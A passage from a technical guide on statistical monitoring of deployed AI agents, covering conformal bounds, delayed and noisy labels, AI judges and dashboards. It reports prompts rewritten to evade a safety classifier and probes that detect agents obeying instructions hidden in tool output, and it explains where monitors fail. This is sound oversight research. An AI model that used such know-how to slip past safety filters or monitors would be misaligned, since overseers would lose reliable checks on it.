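A 90% prediction interval for tomorrow's count therefore has to run from zero to three instead of from zero to two. The model treats days as independent, which is wrong if a burst lasts several days.

Block resampling can handle longer bursts without a formula for the correlation. The auditors cut the record into blocks of consecutive days, each longer than a typical burst. They draw blocks at random, with replacement, until they have a new record of the original length, and calculate its incident rate. They repeat this a few thousand times and use the range of the middle 95% of the rates as the bound. The bound is approximate, requires many blocks, and is valid only if the auditors check the record once. It also can't allow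 for a burst worse than any in the record.

The empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence doesn't require independent sessions, so it needs no correction for clustering when used to bound the running risk. Clustering can invalidate the bound from the uniform mixture.

### Using the size of each miss

ACI reacts equally to a score just outside the interval and one far beyond it. Error-quantified conformal inference (ECI), the method in *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, adds a term to quantile tracking that depends on the distance. If sₜ is the new error and qₜ the threshold, the update is

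qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η[errₜ − α + (sₜ − qₜ)f′(sₜ − qₜ)]

Here f is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and f′ is its slope. The experiments used f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−cx)), where c sets the steepness. The extra term grows with the distance at first, peaks at 0.22 when the distance is about 1.5/c, and then fades towards zero. It is designed to fade so that one extreme value doesn't distort the intervals that follow.

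This design limits ECI's response to a burst. Quantile tracking raises the threshold by 0.9η after a miss. ECI's extra term speeds up this widening by at most a quarter, and it adds almost nothing after the worst misses. The term has a larger effect on narrowing. Quantile tracking lowers the threshold by 0.1η after a success, but ECI can lower it by 0.32η after a comfortable success, so ECI may narrow about three times as fast after a burst.

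The guarantees hold however the data arise, provided that errors have an upper limit B and that the extra term and the slope of f are bounded. With a 10% target and a step size above 20B, one theorem guarantees at most one miss in any ten consecutive hours, because a single miss raises the threshold above every possible error and the next nine intervals cannot miss. This theorem doesn't apply to the experiments, which used much smaller steps scaled to the recent range of errors.

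The other theorem covers any step sizes, but its bound on the coverage gap includes a part of roughly c times B that never shrinks. For a risk score between 0 and 1, c = 1 gives a useless bound of about 100 percentage points. Setting c = 0.01 reduces this part to one percentage point, but the extra term is then at most 0.0025 and has almost no effect.

The paper reports tests on two share prices, electricity demand, temperatures in Delhi and simulated data with two abrupt changes. ECI's coverage was close to 90% in every test, and its intervals were often narrower. On Amazon's share price with the Prophet forecaster, its average width was 47.0, against 55.2 for quantile tracking. With a better forecaster, the difference was small (17.5 against 18.1).

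A variant called ECI-cutoff did even better on the share prices. It uses the extra term only when the distance exceeds the whole range of recent errors, which can happen only if the threshold lies outside that range. Since the variant rarely uses the term that distinguishes ECI, much of the improvement may come from the scaled step size.

Du, Luo and Aickelin (2026) tested ECI against their own method in *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting*. On a simulated series with two abrupt changes in growth and volatility, ECI covered only 81.9% of values on average, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points over five runs. Four runs near 90% and one near 50% would produce about these figures, so ECI may have failed badly in one run rather than slightly in all five. On two other simulated series, it covered 90.0%.

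Du and colleagues also use the size of the error, but add a weaker opposing term based on the ordinary conformal threshold for recent data. On Google's share price, the width changed by an average of 8.3 per step with neither term, 9.9 with the error's size alone and 6.9 with both. The combination gave the steadiest widths on all five real datasets. However, its long-run guarantee also includes a gap that doesn't vanish.

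### Trimming outliers

Errors from a burst stay in the calibration set afterwards and widen the interval. In *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) analyse calibration data in which a small share of the errors come from a different distribution. They measure coverage only on "clean" observations, which in monitoring are the ordinary hours. If the contaminating errors tend to be larger than the clean ones, coverage on clean observations stays at or above its target, but the intervals may be too wide.

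*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) shows that more data doesn't remove this effect if the contaminated share stays the same. When that share is δ, the interval covers (1 − α)/(1 − δ) of clean observations in the worst case. The table applies this formula to 1,000 calibration errors and a 90% target, with widths calculated for normally distributed errors.

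| Burst errors among the 1,000 | Coverage of ordinary hours | Extra width |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91.8% | 6% |
| 50 | 94.7% | 18% |
| 80 | 97.8% | 40% |
| more than 100 | 100% | depends on the burst errors |

The analysis by Zhang and colleagues requires δ to be smaller than α. At a 99% target, just over ten burst errors in 1,000 are enough to determine the width of every interval.

Deleting the largest errors would narrow the interval again, but an operator can easily delete too many. If the set contains 20 burst errors and the operator removes the largest 50, coverage of ordinary hours falls to about 87%. Coverage falls much further if the monitor deletes every miss as an outlier. With a constant working rate, it drops from 90% to 81%, then to 73%, and keeps falling as the monitor deletes more ordinary errors.

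In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found that removing the highest-scoring points from the reference data without checking them could raise the false-alarm rate far above its limit. They instead have people check a small number of these points, for example 50, and remove only confirmed outliers. In their experiments, this improved detection while keeping false alarms under control.

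Clarkson and colleagues' remedy is contamination-robust conformal prediction, which adjusts the prediction sets instead of deleting data. It applies to classification with mislabeled data, so it can't correct the hourly risk interval. On photographs with real labeling mistakes, it reduced the excess coverage and produced considerably smaller sets.

Operators should trim confirmed anomalies from an alarm's calibration set, even if those anomalies are what they want to monitor. The alarm compares new hours with ordinary ones, so leaving old burst errors in the set makes it less sensitive. If 20 burst errors remain among 1,000 errors, an hour as bad as those in the last burst gets a conformal p-value of about 1%, instead of 0.1% with a clean set.

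A bound on risk should include data from bursts of anomalies, because excluding it limits the bound's guarantee to ordinary hours. If bursts make up 2% of all hours, a 90% interval calculated without them may cover 88% of hours overall and none of the burst hours. For the same reason, auditors who drop the burst days from the record no longer have a valid bound on the running risk.

### Widening fast and narrowing slowly

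An operator who worries about the next burst may want the interval to widen quickly and narrow slowly. ACI already does this, because at a 10% target a miss moves αₜ nine times as far as a success. But this ratio also determines the long-run miss rate. If a miss lowers αₜ by u and a success raises it by d, the movements balance when the share of misses is d/(u + d). Doubling only the response to misses, from 0.0045 to 0.009, lowers the long-run miss rate from 10% to 5.3%. The long-run guarantee still holds, but at the new rate, so the dashboard's 90% label is wrong.

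*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) describes a similar bias in monitors that receive false reports of misses and successes. If false misses outnumber false successes, the threshold rises more often than the real outcomes justify. An operator who deliberately counts some successes as misses to keep the bounds wide after a burst introduces the same bias.

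Feldman and colleagues speed up widening without changing the target. Their method uses a "stretching" function to convert the calibration parameter into interval width, and the long-run guarantee holds whichever function the operator chooses. The best-performing version responds to the size of the last error and limits the effect of any single outlier. On the five real datasets, it gave narrower intervals than the unstretched version and a miss-streak length closer to 1.11.

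The operator can keep the bounds from becoming too narrow before a burst by capping αₜ at 0.10. Every window then starts with αₜ at 0.10 or lower, so by the counting argument behind ACI's guarantee, no window can contain more than 21 misses above the expected number. A 200-hour window, for example, can contain at most 41 misses. Without the cap, αₜ could rise during a long quiet period and allow many more misses in the window that follows. However, the cap makes the guarantee one-sided, because the interval may cover far more than 90% of outcomes when forecasts improve.

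Gui and colleagues extend their theorem to cover separate limits on excess misses and excess successes, and the looser limit determines how fast the total hourly error has to grow. On stable data, an operator may therefore be able to limit misses strictly without losing much accuracy, provided that the number of successes is free to vary.

Asymmetric widening meets the objection about anomalies better than trimming does, because it still counts every anomaly. However, frequent bursts keep the bounds wide nearly all the time, so the bounds show that the agent is sometimes unpredictable but not whether anything is wrong now.

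### Showing a short and a long window

Two bounds with different memories can keep these questions apart. Suppose the incident rate is 10% on days 101 to 103 and then returns to 1%, instead of rising permanently. If the counts match their averages, the textbook 95% intervals are:

| | Last ten days | Whole record |
|---|---|---|
| Day 103, end of the burst | 2.5% to 4.9% | 1.05% to 1.48% |
| Day 113, ten days later | 0.4% to 1.6% | 1.03% to 1.44% |

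On day 103 only the short window shows that something is wrong, though even its bound is far below 10%. By day 113 the short window no longer covers the burst, while the whole record still does, and its bound excludes the current rate of 1%. Showing both bounds keeps every anomaly in the record and makes clear whether a high average comes from recent or older incidents.

If both bounds have 95% coverage, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. An operator who acts on either should therefore set both to 97.5%. Both also need the correction for clustering, and repeated looks can still raise the chance that the ten-day bound is wrong at some point.

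Two hourly prediction intervals can be combined in a similar way. A range that covers both intervals misses the observed value only when both intervals miss it, so its miss rate is no higher than that of either one. Showing only their overlap would be risky, because the overlap misses whenever either interval does, which can happen up to 20% of the time with two 90% intervals.

### Telling a burst from a shift

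An operator who knows how long earlier bursts lasted can use the duration of the anomalies to help tell a burst from a lasting change. Suppose bursts have been ten times as common as lasting changes, and a burst has a 70% chance of continuing for another hour, so it lasts about three hours on average. After k hours of anomalies, the odds in favour of a burst are 10 × 0.7^(k − 1) to 1. They start at ten to one, are about even after seven or eight hours, and fall to one in fifteen after 15 hours. If bursts lasted 20 hours on average, the odds would take about 46 hours to become even. A release when the anomalies began would shift the odds towards a lasting change, and a known outage would shift them towards a burst.

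Until the cause is clear, the interval has to widen, because both explanations imply larger errors for now. The monitor should keep its old calibration errors for the time being, rather than discard them as in a full reset, and can start a second set with the errors since the alarm. It shows the full range from 0 to 1 for the first nine hours, then the wider of the two sets' intervals. If the errors within each regime are independent, this interval has at least 90% coverage whether the new behaviour continues or the old one returns.

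The operator should decide in advance when to choose between the sets, for example after 15 hours of anomalies if bursts last three hours. If the stream returns to normal before then, the monitor goes back to the old set and saves the burst errors for the next burst. Otherwise it drops the old set. While the cause is unknown, the display should also show that it is unknown, so that nobody mistakes the wide interval for a settled estimate.

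If bursts recur, the monitor can calibrate ordinary and burst hours separately. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) analyses a method that predicts the current state (here, ordinary or burst) and calibrates separately for each state. The bound on the method's overall coverage gap is the share of wrongly predicted states multiplied by the largest calibration error within a state.

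Using a separate copy of ACI for burst hours can greatly reduce misses during bursts. Suppose ten bursts of ten hours each are separated by 90 quiet hours. A single copy could miss all 100 burst hours and still have exactly 10% misses overall. A separate copy for burst hours can miss at most 31 of the 100 hours assigned to it, although some of its other intervals may be unlimited. The monitor would still have to recognise each burst before issuing the interval, so the ordinary copy would usually handle the first hour of each burst.

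## Working with late, scarce or wrong labels

Every method that adjusts a bound needs feedback on whether the last bound held. So far the hourly risk monitor has received this feedback on time and without errors. In practice, the people who confirm its scores may take days, check only a few cases or get some of them wrong.

The software also needs a separate value for a missing label. If the monitor records it as a success, a run of missing labels narrows ACI's interval just as a run of real successes would, even though the operator has no information about those hours.

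### Late labels

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse ACI when every result arrives late by the same amount. Let τ (tau) be the number of hours between issuing an interval and learning whether it missed. Ordinary ACI has τ = 1. The delayed update is

working rate for hour t + τ = working rate for hour t + γ(α − errₜ)

With τ = 5, the result for hour 1 changes the rate for hour 6, whose result changes the rate for hour 11, and so on. Hours 2, 7 and 12 form a separate chain. The monitor therefore runs five interleaved copies of ACI, each updating once every five hours.

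The counting argument behind ACI's long-run guarantee applies to each copy. If all copies start at α₁, adding up their limits shows that after T hours the share of misses differs from α by at most

τ(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

This is τ times the limit for ordinary ACI. For labels that arrive a day late (τ = 24), it is 43 percentage points after 10,000 hours, instead of 1.8. The limit on excess misses is tighter. Each of the 24 copies can have at most 21 more misses than expected, or 504 in total, so the share of misses can't exceed 15%.

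The interleaved copies also react slowly. Suppose an update to the agent makes every interval miss until αₜ falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Ordinary ACI reaches 0.02 after 18 misses. With a one-day delay, each of the 24 copies must also miss 18 times but receives only one result a day, so the intervals keep missing for 18 days.

The operator could instead keep a single working rate and apply every result to it on arrival. The misses then stop after about 41 hours, but the results for 23 of them have yet to arrive. Those results push αₜ down to about −0.08, so the monitor issues unlimited intervals for roughly eight days. The counting argument still applies and allows at most 62 more misses than expected. This version suits an operator who would accept a week of useless intervals to avoid two and a half weeks of wrong ones.

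A larger step can also speed up the response. Under the hidden Markov assumptions of Gibbs and Candès, El Halabi and Brandt extend the limit on the hourly gap between the miss probability and its target to delayed labels. The limit now depends on how far the ideal working rate moves during the delay of τ hours, instead of in one hour. If the rate moves by 0.05 once every 1,000 hours on average, a one-day delay raises the limit on the root-mean-square gap from 11 to 49 percentage points at a step size of γ = 0.005. The step size that minimises the limit grows with the square root of the delay, in this case from 0.01 to about 0.05.

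### How long late feedback stays useful

Yesterday's result helps only if yesterday's conditions still apply. El Halabi and Brandt express this as a delay-to-memory ratio, τ/L, where τ is the delay and L is the number of steps it takes for the correlation between earlier and later errors to fall to 37%. If steps are hourly and each error is 0.95 times the previous one plus noise, L is about 19.5 hours, so a one-day delay gives a ratio of 1.2.

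They tested the ratio on simulated forecast errors with delays of 1 to 40 steps. Their main measure was the interval score, which for a 10% target miss rate is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which it missed. They then checked whether scores varied less among simulations with similar ratios than among simulations with similar delays, as they should if the ratio is the better guide.

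Grouping by ratio reduced this variation by 79% for autocorrelated errors, by 46% when only the size of the errors was persistent, and by 9% to 27% when the stream switched at random between two hidden regimes. With autocorrelated errors, large steps worked best below a ratio of about 1, because recent misses still carried information about the next outcome. Above that ratio, the best steps were usually much smaller. When the errors were independent, the delay made no difference.

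The ratio was a better guide to whether the monitor should divide errors by their current typical size. Dividing generally helped while the delay was shorter than the memory, but could do harm at longer delays, because the typical size had changed by the time the outcome arrived. The simulated monitor was given the true current size, which a real monitor would have to estimate.

The ratio did not predict the worst local coverage. Streams with the same ratio but different persistence had different coverage gaps in their worst windows, so a favourable ratio is no evidence that coverage will hold in every window.

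No memory length exists for a sudden change. Longer delays generally deepened the drop in coverage but did not consistently prolong it. After a shift of four standard deviations, coverage took 131 steps to recover with a delay of 5 and 114 steps with a delay of 40. El Halabi and Brandt chose the best step size for each delay in hindsight, and the longest delays had larger steps. An operator who sets one step size in advance should expect slower recovery.

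### Letting an AI judge label most cases

When human labels are scarce, an AI judge can label the remaining cases, and the human labels can correct its bias. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add this correction to the alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which compares a lower bound on the running risk with a fixed standard. For each batch of cases, the estimated risk is

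η × (judge's rate on cases without human labels) + (human rate on labeled cases) − η × (judge's rate on the same labeled cases)

Here η (eta) sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose people check 1,000 of the coding agent's sessions and find incidents in 1.0%. The judge reports incidents in 2.5% of the same sessions and in 2.4% of 50,000 others. With η = 1, the estimate is 2.4 + 1.0 − 2.5, or 0.9%.

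A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the labeled cases are a random sample and the operator sets η using only earlier data. A constant bias in the judge cancels out because the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both sets of sessions.

For rare incidents, precision depends heavily on false reports. Suppose the true incident rate is 1%, the judge catches 80% of incidents, and unlabeled sessions are plentiful:

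| Harmless sessions that the judge reports as incidents | Best η | Reduction in variance | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 35% | 1.5 times as many human labels |
| 0.1% | 0.89 | 71% | 3.4 times as many human labels |

With η = 1, the judge in the first row would make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the best η from the last 60 batches.

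The alarm's original guarantee against false alarms still holds as long as every batch has at least one human label. Batch estimates can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 (with η = 1, anywhere from −1 to 2), and allowing for this in the proof widens the bound somewhat when there is little data.

In the experiments, each batch had one human-labeled case and 15 without human labels, and the permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%, much higher than most operators would accept. The main language-model test used a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to answer benchmark questions. From batch 200 on, it received questions that a larger model had failed. The running risk passed its limit at batch 280. The alarm came at about batch 530 with human labels alone and about batch 500 when the judge was also used.

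A better judge made a larger difference. With an adaptive η, the alarm came on average at batch 509 with the weakest of five judges and at batch 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. That shortens the delay between passing the limit and the alarm from about 250 batches to 170. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the risk passed its limit at batch 600, and the alarm came at about batch 760 instead of 800. A method that used no human labels raised no alarm during the test.

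### Why reviewing only flagged cases gives the wrong rate

Many companies have people review only the cases that an automatic filter has flagged. Suppose the coding agent has 100 incidents in 10,000 sessions, and the filter flags 300 sessions, 60 of which contain incidents. The incident rate among the reviewed sessions is 20%. Dividing the 60 known incidents by all 10,000 sessions gives 0.6%. The true rate is 1%, which reviewers can't determine from flagged sessions alone.

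The error can also hide a rise in the incident rate. If an update quadruples the true rate to 4% but makes incidents harder for the filter to detect, reviewers might find only 40 of the 400 incidents, and the estimate would fall to 0.4%.

Random audits of the unflagged sessions solve this. The auditors review every flagged session and each unflagged one with a probability of 5%. Under inverse-probability weighting, each incident they find among the unflagged sessions counts as 20 (1/0.05). On average they find two of the 40 hidden incidents, which count as 40, so the estimate averages 60 + 40 = 100 incidents, or 1%.

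The estimate requires about 785 reviews and has a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points. Spreading the same number of reviews evenly over all sessions would give 0.34 points, so using the filter to direct audits improves precision slightly. The weights widen the bound when probabilities are low, because a single incident can then change the estimate a lot.

The operator has to record each session's review probability before anyone reviews it, and that probability must be above zero. If auditors never open sessions from one customer, no weighting can account for that customer's incidents. A gate that blocks risky actions has the same problem with the actions it rejects. The gate could let a small random share of those actions through if the operator can tolerate the consequences.

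The same weights work for prediction intervals. In Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, a robot forecasts what a human expert would do and receives the expert's answer only some of the time. If pₜ is the known probability of receiving the answer at time t, the threshold changes only when an answer arrives, and then by

(η/pₜ)(errₜ − α)

In this formula, η is the step size of quantile tracking. With η = 0.01 and a 10% chance of an answer, an observed miss raises the threshold by 0.09, and an observed success lowers it by 0.01. Without dividing by the chance of an answer, the updates would hold the miss rate at 10% only among the checked hours. That matters if auditors check every hour in which the agent has write access but few others.

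Zhao and colleagues state the long-run guarantee as if it held for every record, but it can only hold on average over the random checks, because those checks could by chance leave out most of the misses. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) states it as an average, with a limit that grows as the lowest checking probability falls. For the hourly risk monitor with 10% of hours checked, the number of misses in a single record would typically differ from its target by about 90 after 10,000 hours, or 0.9 percentage points in the miss rate.

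Large steps widen intervals more when labels are scarce. In Zhao and colleagues' test on Amazon's share price, with 10% of prices observed, small and moderate steps kept coverage near 90% with narrow intervals. The largest step, which the weighting multiplied by ten, produced much wider intervals.

### Wrong labels

An AI judge that decides whether each interval missed can report a false miss or overlook a real one. ACI brings the share of *reported* misses to the target, so the actual share can be above or below it, depending on how often the judge makes each error.

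Suppose the judge reports 5% of successes as misses and overlooks 10% of real misses. If m is the actual miss rate, the reported miss rate is 0.05(1 − m) + 0.9m. Setting this equal to the 10% target gives m = 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. The bounds are too wide because the monitor keeps widening them in response to successes that the judge reported as misses.

If the judge instead overlooks half of all misses and never reports a false one, the reported miss rate is 0.5m, where m is the actual rate. When the actual rate is 20%, the bounds are too narrow, but the operator's log still shows the promised 10%.

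In general, with a share f of successes reported as misses and a share o of misses overlooked, the actual miss rate settles at (α − f)/(1 − f − o):

| False misses (f) | Overlooked misses (o) | Actual miss rate at a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5.9% |
| 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 11.1% |
| 10% | any share below 90% | 0% |

In the third row, the two errors nearly cancel. In the last row, false misses alone account for the entire target miss rate, so the monitor widens its intervals until they can't miss. Because successes are nine times as common as misses, mislabeling a small share of successes as misses changes the recorded miss rate as much as overlooking a large share of real misses.

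Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for quantile tracking that holds for any sequence of errors. Over T steps, the share of misses equals the target minus (false misses − overlooked misses)/T, apart from a term for the movement of the threshold. In the first example, 10,000 hours contain about 471 false misses and 59 overlooked ones. The difference of 412, or 4.1 percentage points, accounts for the drop from 10% to 5.9%.

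The threshold term can also become a problem, because false misses can keep raising the threshold after it exceeds the largest possible error. The paper's first remedy, filtering, ignores reports that must be wrong. If the interval covers every possible outcome, the monitor records a success whatever the judge reports, and if the interval is empty, it records a miss. Filtering stops the threshold from drifting far outside its normal range, but it doesn't correct the bias within that range, so it wouldn't improve either of the two examples above much.

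The second remedy, active compensation, estimates the error rate and adjusts for it. At selected times the monitor deliberately issues a full or an empty interval, so that it knows the correct answer and can check the report. Nine tenths of these tests use full intervals, which keeps the miss rate during testing near 10%. If a share p of all reports is wrong in either direction, the monitor then replaces each report (1 for a miss, 0 for a success) with

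(report − p)/(1 − 2p)

At a label error rate of p = 5%, a reported miss counts as 1.06 and a reported success as −0.06. Averaged over random label errors, the corrected value equals the true result.

Wang and colleagues tested the remedies on 10,000 images from 100 classes, with independent errors and a 90% coverage target. As p increased, the uncorrected method's prediction sets grew until they contained nearly every class, and its coverage approached 100%. Filtering helped but left coverage too high. Active compensation with 50 test rounds kept coverage close to 90%, almost as if the feedback had been correct.

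In a second experiment, which predicted ratings of photographs, half of all reports were wrong on average, but the errors came in long stretches. Independent errors at that rate would have made the reports worthless. Because the errors came in stretches, an occasional test was enough to show whether reports were currently correct or reversed, and compensating for the errors worked well as long as the tests were frequent compared with the length of the stretches.

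These results cover only part of the problem with AI judges, because the experiment with independent errors made false alarms and overlooked misses equally likely, which at a 10% target always makes the bounds too wide. The more dangerous judge, which overlooks half of the misses, needs a correction with separate rates for false alarms (f) and overlooked misses (o), (report − f)/(1 − f − o). The 50 test rounds are poorly suited to estimating these rates, since only five use an empty interval and can reveal an overlooked miss. Even those five may be misleading, because a judge could easily recognise that an empty interval missed and still overlook a score just outside a normal one.

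Randomly rechecking the judge's ordinary reports avoids this difficulty, provided that people also check the reported successes, because those contain the misses the judge overlooked. If the recheck includes 100 real misses and the judge overlooked 50 of them, the judge probably overlooks between 40% and 60% of all misses. The corrected miss rate would then be between 8.3% and 12.5%, instead of 20%.

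### Predictions that nobody checks

Some monitors receive the correct answer only when their prediction included it. For example, a monitor might offer a reviewer a short list of possible causes, and the reviewer picks one or moves on. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* studies this kind of feedback. ACI can still update its working rate, because a missing answer means a miss. The calibration set is a bigger problem because it receives errors only from cases where the prediction included the correct answer. The largest errors never enter it, so the prediction sets become too small for a given working rate.

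*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) covers the harder setting in which nobody ever checks an issued prediction. For each input, the monitor either issues a prediction set or gets the true label from a person. A safety filter works this way if it handles most prompts itself and passes a few to a human.

The OCPQ method requests the true label for each case with a small fixed probability. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that case, including thresholds the monitor has never used. The method divides these results by the probability of requesting a label, adds them up, and favours the smallest thresholds that would have covered the true labels.

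With K candidate thresholds and T cases, the expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3)

where the operator chooses β, and a case passed to a human counts as a miss. For 32 thresholds and 10,000 cases, the monitor asks about 4.6% of them, and the second term is 22 percentage points. Setting β to 0.9 therefore guarantees only 68%. Reducing the term to 5 points takes about 840,000 cases. A service with 10,000 prompts a day would reach that number in 12 weeks, but an hourly risk monitor would need 96 years.

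OCPQ performed better in practice than its guarantee. Skalse and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort prompts into one safe and 13 harmful categories, then tested it on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 versions rewritten to evade detection. The rewriting lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79% to 59%. OCPQ received labels for only about 5% of the prompts but matched the coverage of ACI, which received every label, by using somewhat larger prediction sets.

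Coverage on the rewritten prompts was still modest, at 72% with β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, and each set contained about three categories. The theorem also requires the sequence of prompts to be fixed in advance, so it does not apply to attackers who change their prompts after seeing how the monitor responds.

### When evidence goes stale

If labels stop altogether, the monitor cannot correct itself. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) examines this "blind period" in fraud detection, where confirmation can take months. It scores the available evidence from 0 to 1 by combining how complete, recent, reliable and representative it is. The recency score falls as e^(−λδ), where δ is the age of the latest confirmed labels and λ reflects how fast the field changes. A combined score below 0.5 counts as insufficient.

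In a simulation with about 590,000 card transactions, the total was 0.42 after 60 days without labels even though nothing had changed, and 0.24 when the relation between transactions and fraud had changed. Indirect signals, such as shifts in the inputs, detected every change that affected the inputs, but none in which the inputs looked the same and led to different outcomes. An operator therefore can't treat a lack of change in indirect signals as proof that an old bound still holds.

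The score is a management tool, because its weights and limits are choices and it has no coverage guarantee. A bound with a guarantee must widen to allow for whatever could have happened since the last label. Without any assumptions about that period, it becomes too wide to be useful almost at once. On day 100, the upper bound on the coding agent's running risk was 1.58%. If nobody audits day 101, every session that day could have had an incident, so the bound rises to (100 × 1.58 + 100)/101, or 2.6%. After ten unaudited days it is 10.5%.

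A useful bound on the current rate therefore needs an assumption about how fast the rate can change. If the operator assumes at most 0.1 percentage points a day, a bound of 0.6% to 1.5% becomes 0% to 2.5% after ten days without audits. If the company requires a rate below 2%, the upper bound reaches that limit after five days, and the dashboard should then stop claiming that the requirement is met. It should also withdraw the claim as soon as a new version of the agent is released, because an assumption of gradual change doesn't cover releases. The bound on the running risk up to the last audit remains valid, as long as the dashboard shows the date to which it applies.

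For hourly prediction intervals, the monitor can count an overdue label as a miss and correct the entry when the label arrives. With γ = 0.005, the interval becomes unlimited after 23 overdue labels in a row, so about a day of missing results withdraws the bound automatically. Labels that normally take a day should count as overdue only after a day, or the interval would nearly always be unlimited.

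## Testing the bounds and showing them on a dashboard

A monitor that combines several of these methods has settings that include the step size, the calibration window, the alarm threshold and the treatment of overdue labels, and no single theorem covers them all. Before anyone relies on the bounds, the operator can test how these settings work together by replaying the company's own records through the monitor.

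### Replaying old records

For the hourly risk monitor, the test could go like this:

1. Choose all the settings on an early part of the record, such as the first six months, and keep the rest for the test.
2. Go through the test period hour by hour and give the monitor only what it would have had at the time. Each label enters in the hour it arrived, and each forecast comes from the forecaster then in use.
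3. Run two simple alternatives on the same hours: a fixed interval calibrated once at the start, and an interval from a rolling window with a constant working rate.
4. Insert changes of known size at several hundred random hours, one per run. Doubling every forecast error from some hour onwards imitates a regime shift, and doubling them for 3, 10 or 20 hours imitates a burst.
5. Record the local coverage, the typical width, the share of unlimited intervals, the longest run of misses and the recovery time.

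Step 2 is easy to get wrong. If the replay uses labels that someone corrected months later, or divides errors by a typical size calculated from the whole year, it gives the monitor information that wasn't available at the time. The monitor will then look better than it would have been in live use. In step 4, a forecaster that uses recent scores as inputs has to run again on the altered record.

Local coverage varies by chance even when a bound works perfectly. If the true coverage is 90%, the standard error of local coverage over 250 hours is √(0.9 × 0.1/250), or 1.9 percentage points, so local coverage will usually lie between 86% and 94%. If misses cluster enough to triple the variance, the standard error is 3.3 points. A year contains 35 separate 250-hour windows, and the worst of them will typically have about 86% coverage even if misses are independent.

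For the same reason, recovery time is hard to measure in a single run. The operator can instead line up all the runs at the hour of the inserted change and calculate the share of runs whose interval missed in each later hour. With 200 runs, that share has a standard error of about 2 percentage points when the true miss rate is 10%.

The table shows roughly what to expect if errors are normally distributed and double in size. ACI has a step size of 0.005, and both ACI and the rolling window use the errors from the last 1,000 hours.

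| Hours since the errors doubled | Fixed interval misses | Rolling window misses | ACI misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 50 | 41% | 39% | 27% |
| 100 | 41% | 37% | 13% |
| 250 | 41% | 29% | 8% |
| 500 | 41% | 19% | 8% |

ACI's intervals end up slightly too wide because the window still contains some old errors. If ACI does no better than the rolling window in a replay on real records, the operator may as well use the rolling window.

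A replay can still give results that are too favourable if the test period has the same kinds of tasks as the calibration period. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations and predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. (This is a different Gao from the one cited earlier for the agent scores.) Gao set the alarm thresholds using 100 calibration cases, aiming to keep the false-alarm rate below 10%. On 75 test cases with different user tasks, two of the monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20%, although the model and the thresholds had not changed. If the new cases had resembled the old ones, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of a rate of 18.7% or more. An operator should therefore also test on task types that were not used in calibration.

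The test should use the threshold that the live monitor will use. One of Gao's monitors ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, but at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

### AgentPulse, a working dashboard

AgentPulse, built by Gao and colleagues, monitors 50 AI agents hourly. Each agent's score is a weighted average of benchmark results (35%), adoption (25%), online sentiment (20%) and signs of an active developer community (20%). The forecast moves the current score towards an average, closing 0.3% of the gap each hour, or about 7% over a day. Split conformal prediction then adds an interval to the forecast, using 30% of the score history for calibration.

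They compared these intervals with a standard formula that assumes normally distributed changes. The target coverage was 80%.

| Forecast horizon | Coverage, normal / conformal | Width, normal / conformal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% / 82% | 0.021 / 0.016 |
| 24 hours | 83% / 81% | 0.103 / 0.098 |
| 72 hours | 78% / 79% | 0.178 / 0.195 |

Under the normal formula, interval width grows with the square root of the horizon, so it increases 8.5-fold from 1 to 72 hours. The conformal intervals, which follow the actual errors, grew about twelvefold, so no single setting of the normal formula could have given the right width at both 1 and 72 hours. Intervals from bootstrap resampling, which the public ranking Chatbot Arena uses, covered 84% at 24 hours but only 74% at 72.

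After a release of the coding tool Windsurf, ACI widened its intervals by 35% within six hours and narrowed them again over 48 hours. In quiet periods, its intervals were 8% wider than those from split conformal prediction. The paper doesn't give the step size, but it must have been fairly large. If errors are normally distributed, a 35% wider interval means the working rate fell from 0.20 to about 0.08. Even if the intervals missed in all six hours, that drop requires a step size of at least 0.024. With γ = 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used for daily stock data, six misses would have widened the interval by only 6%. That step size is too small for anyone who wants a response like AgentPulse's.

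AgentPulse is weaker evidence than its detail suggests. The paper plots only one release, although it reports that ACI also widened its intervals on weekends and holidays, when there were fewer posts to analyse. Its coverage figures also conflict, because if the 15 volatile agents had 64.6% coverage and the other 35 had 80%, the average would be 75.4%, not the reported 80.4%. The score measures quality and popularity, so a narrow interval doesn't indicate that an agent is safe.

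### Separate calibration for each group

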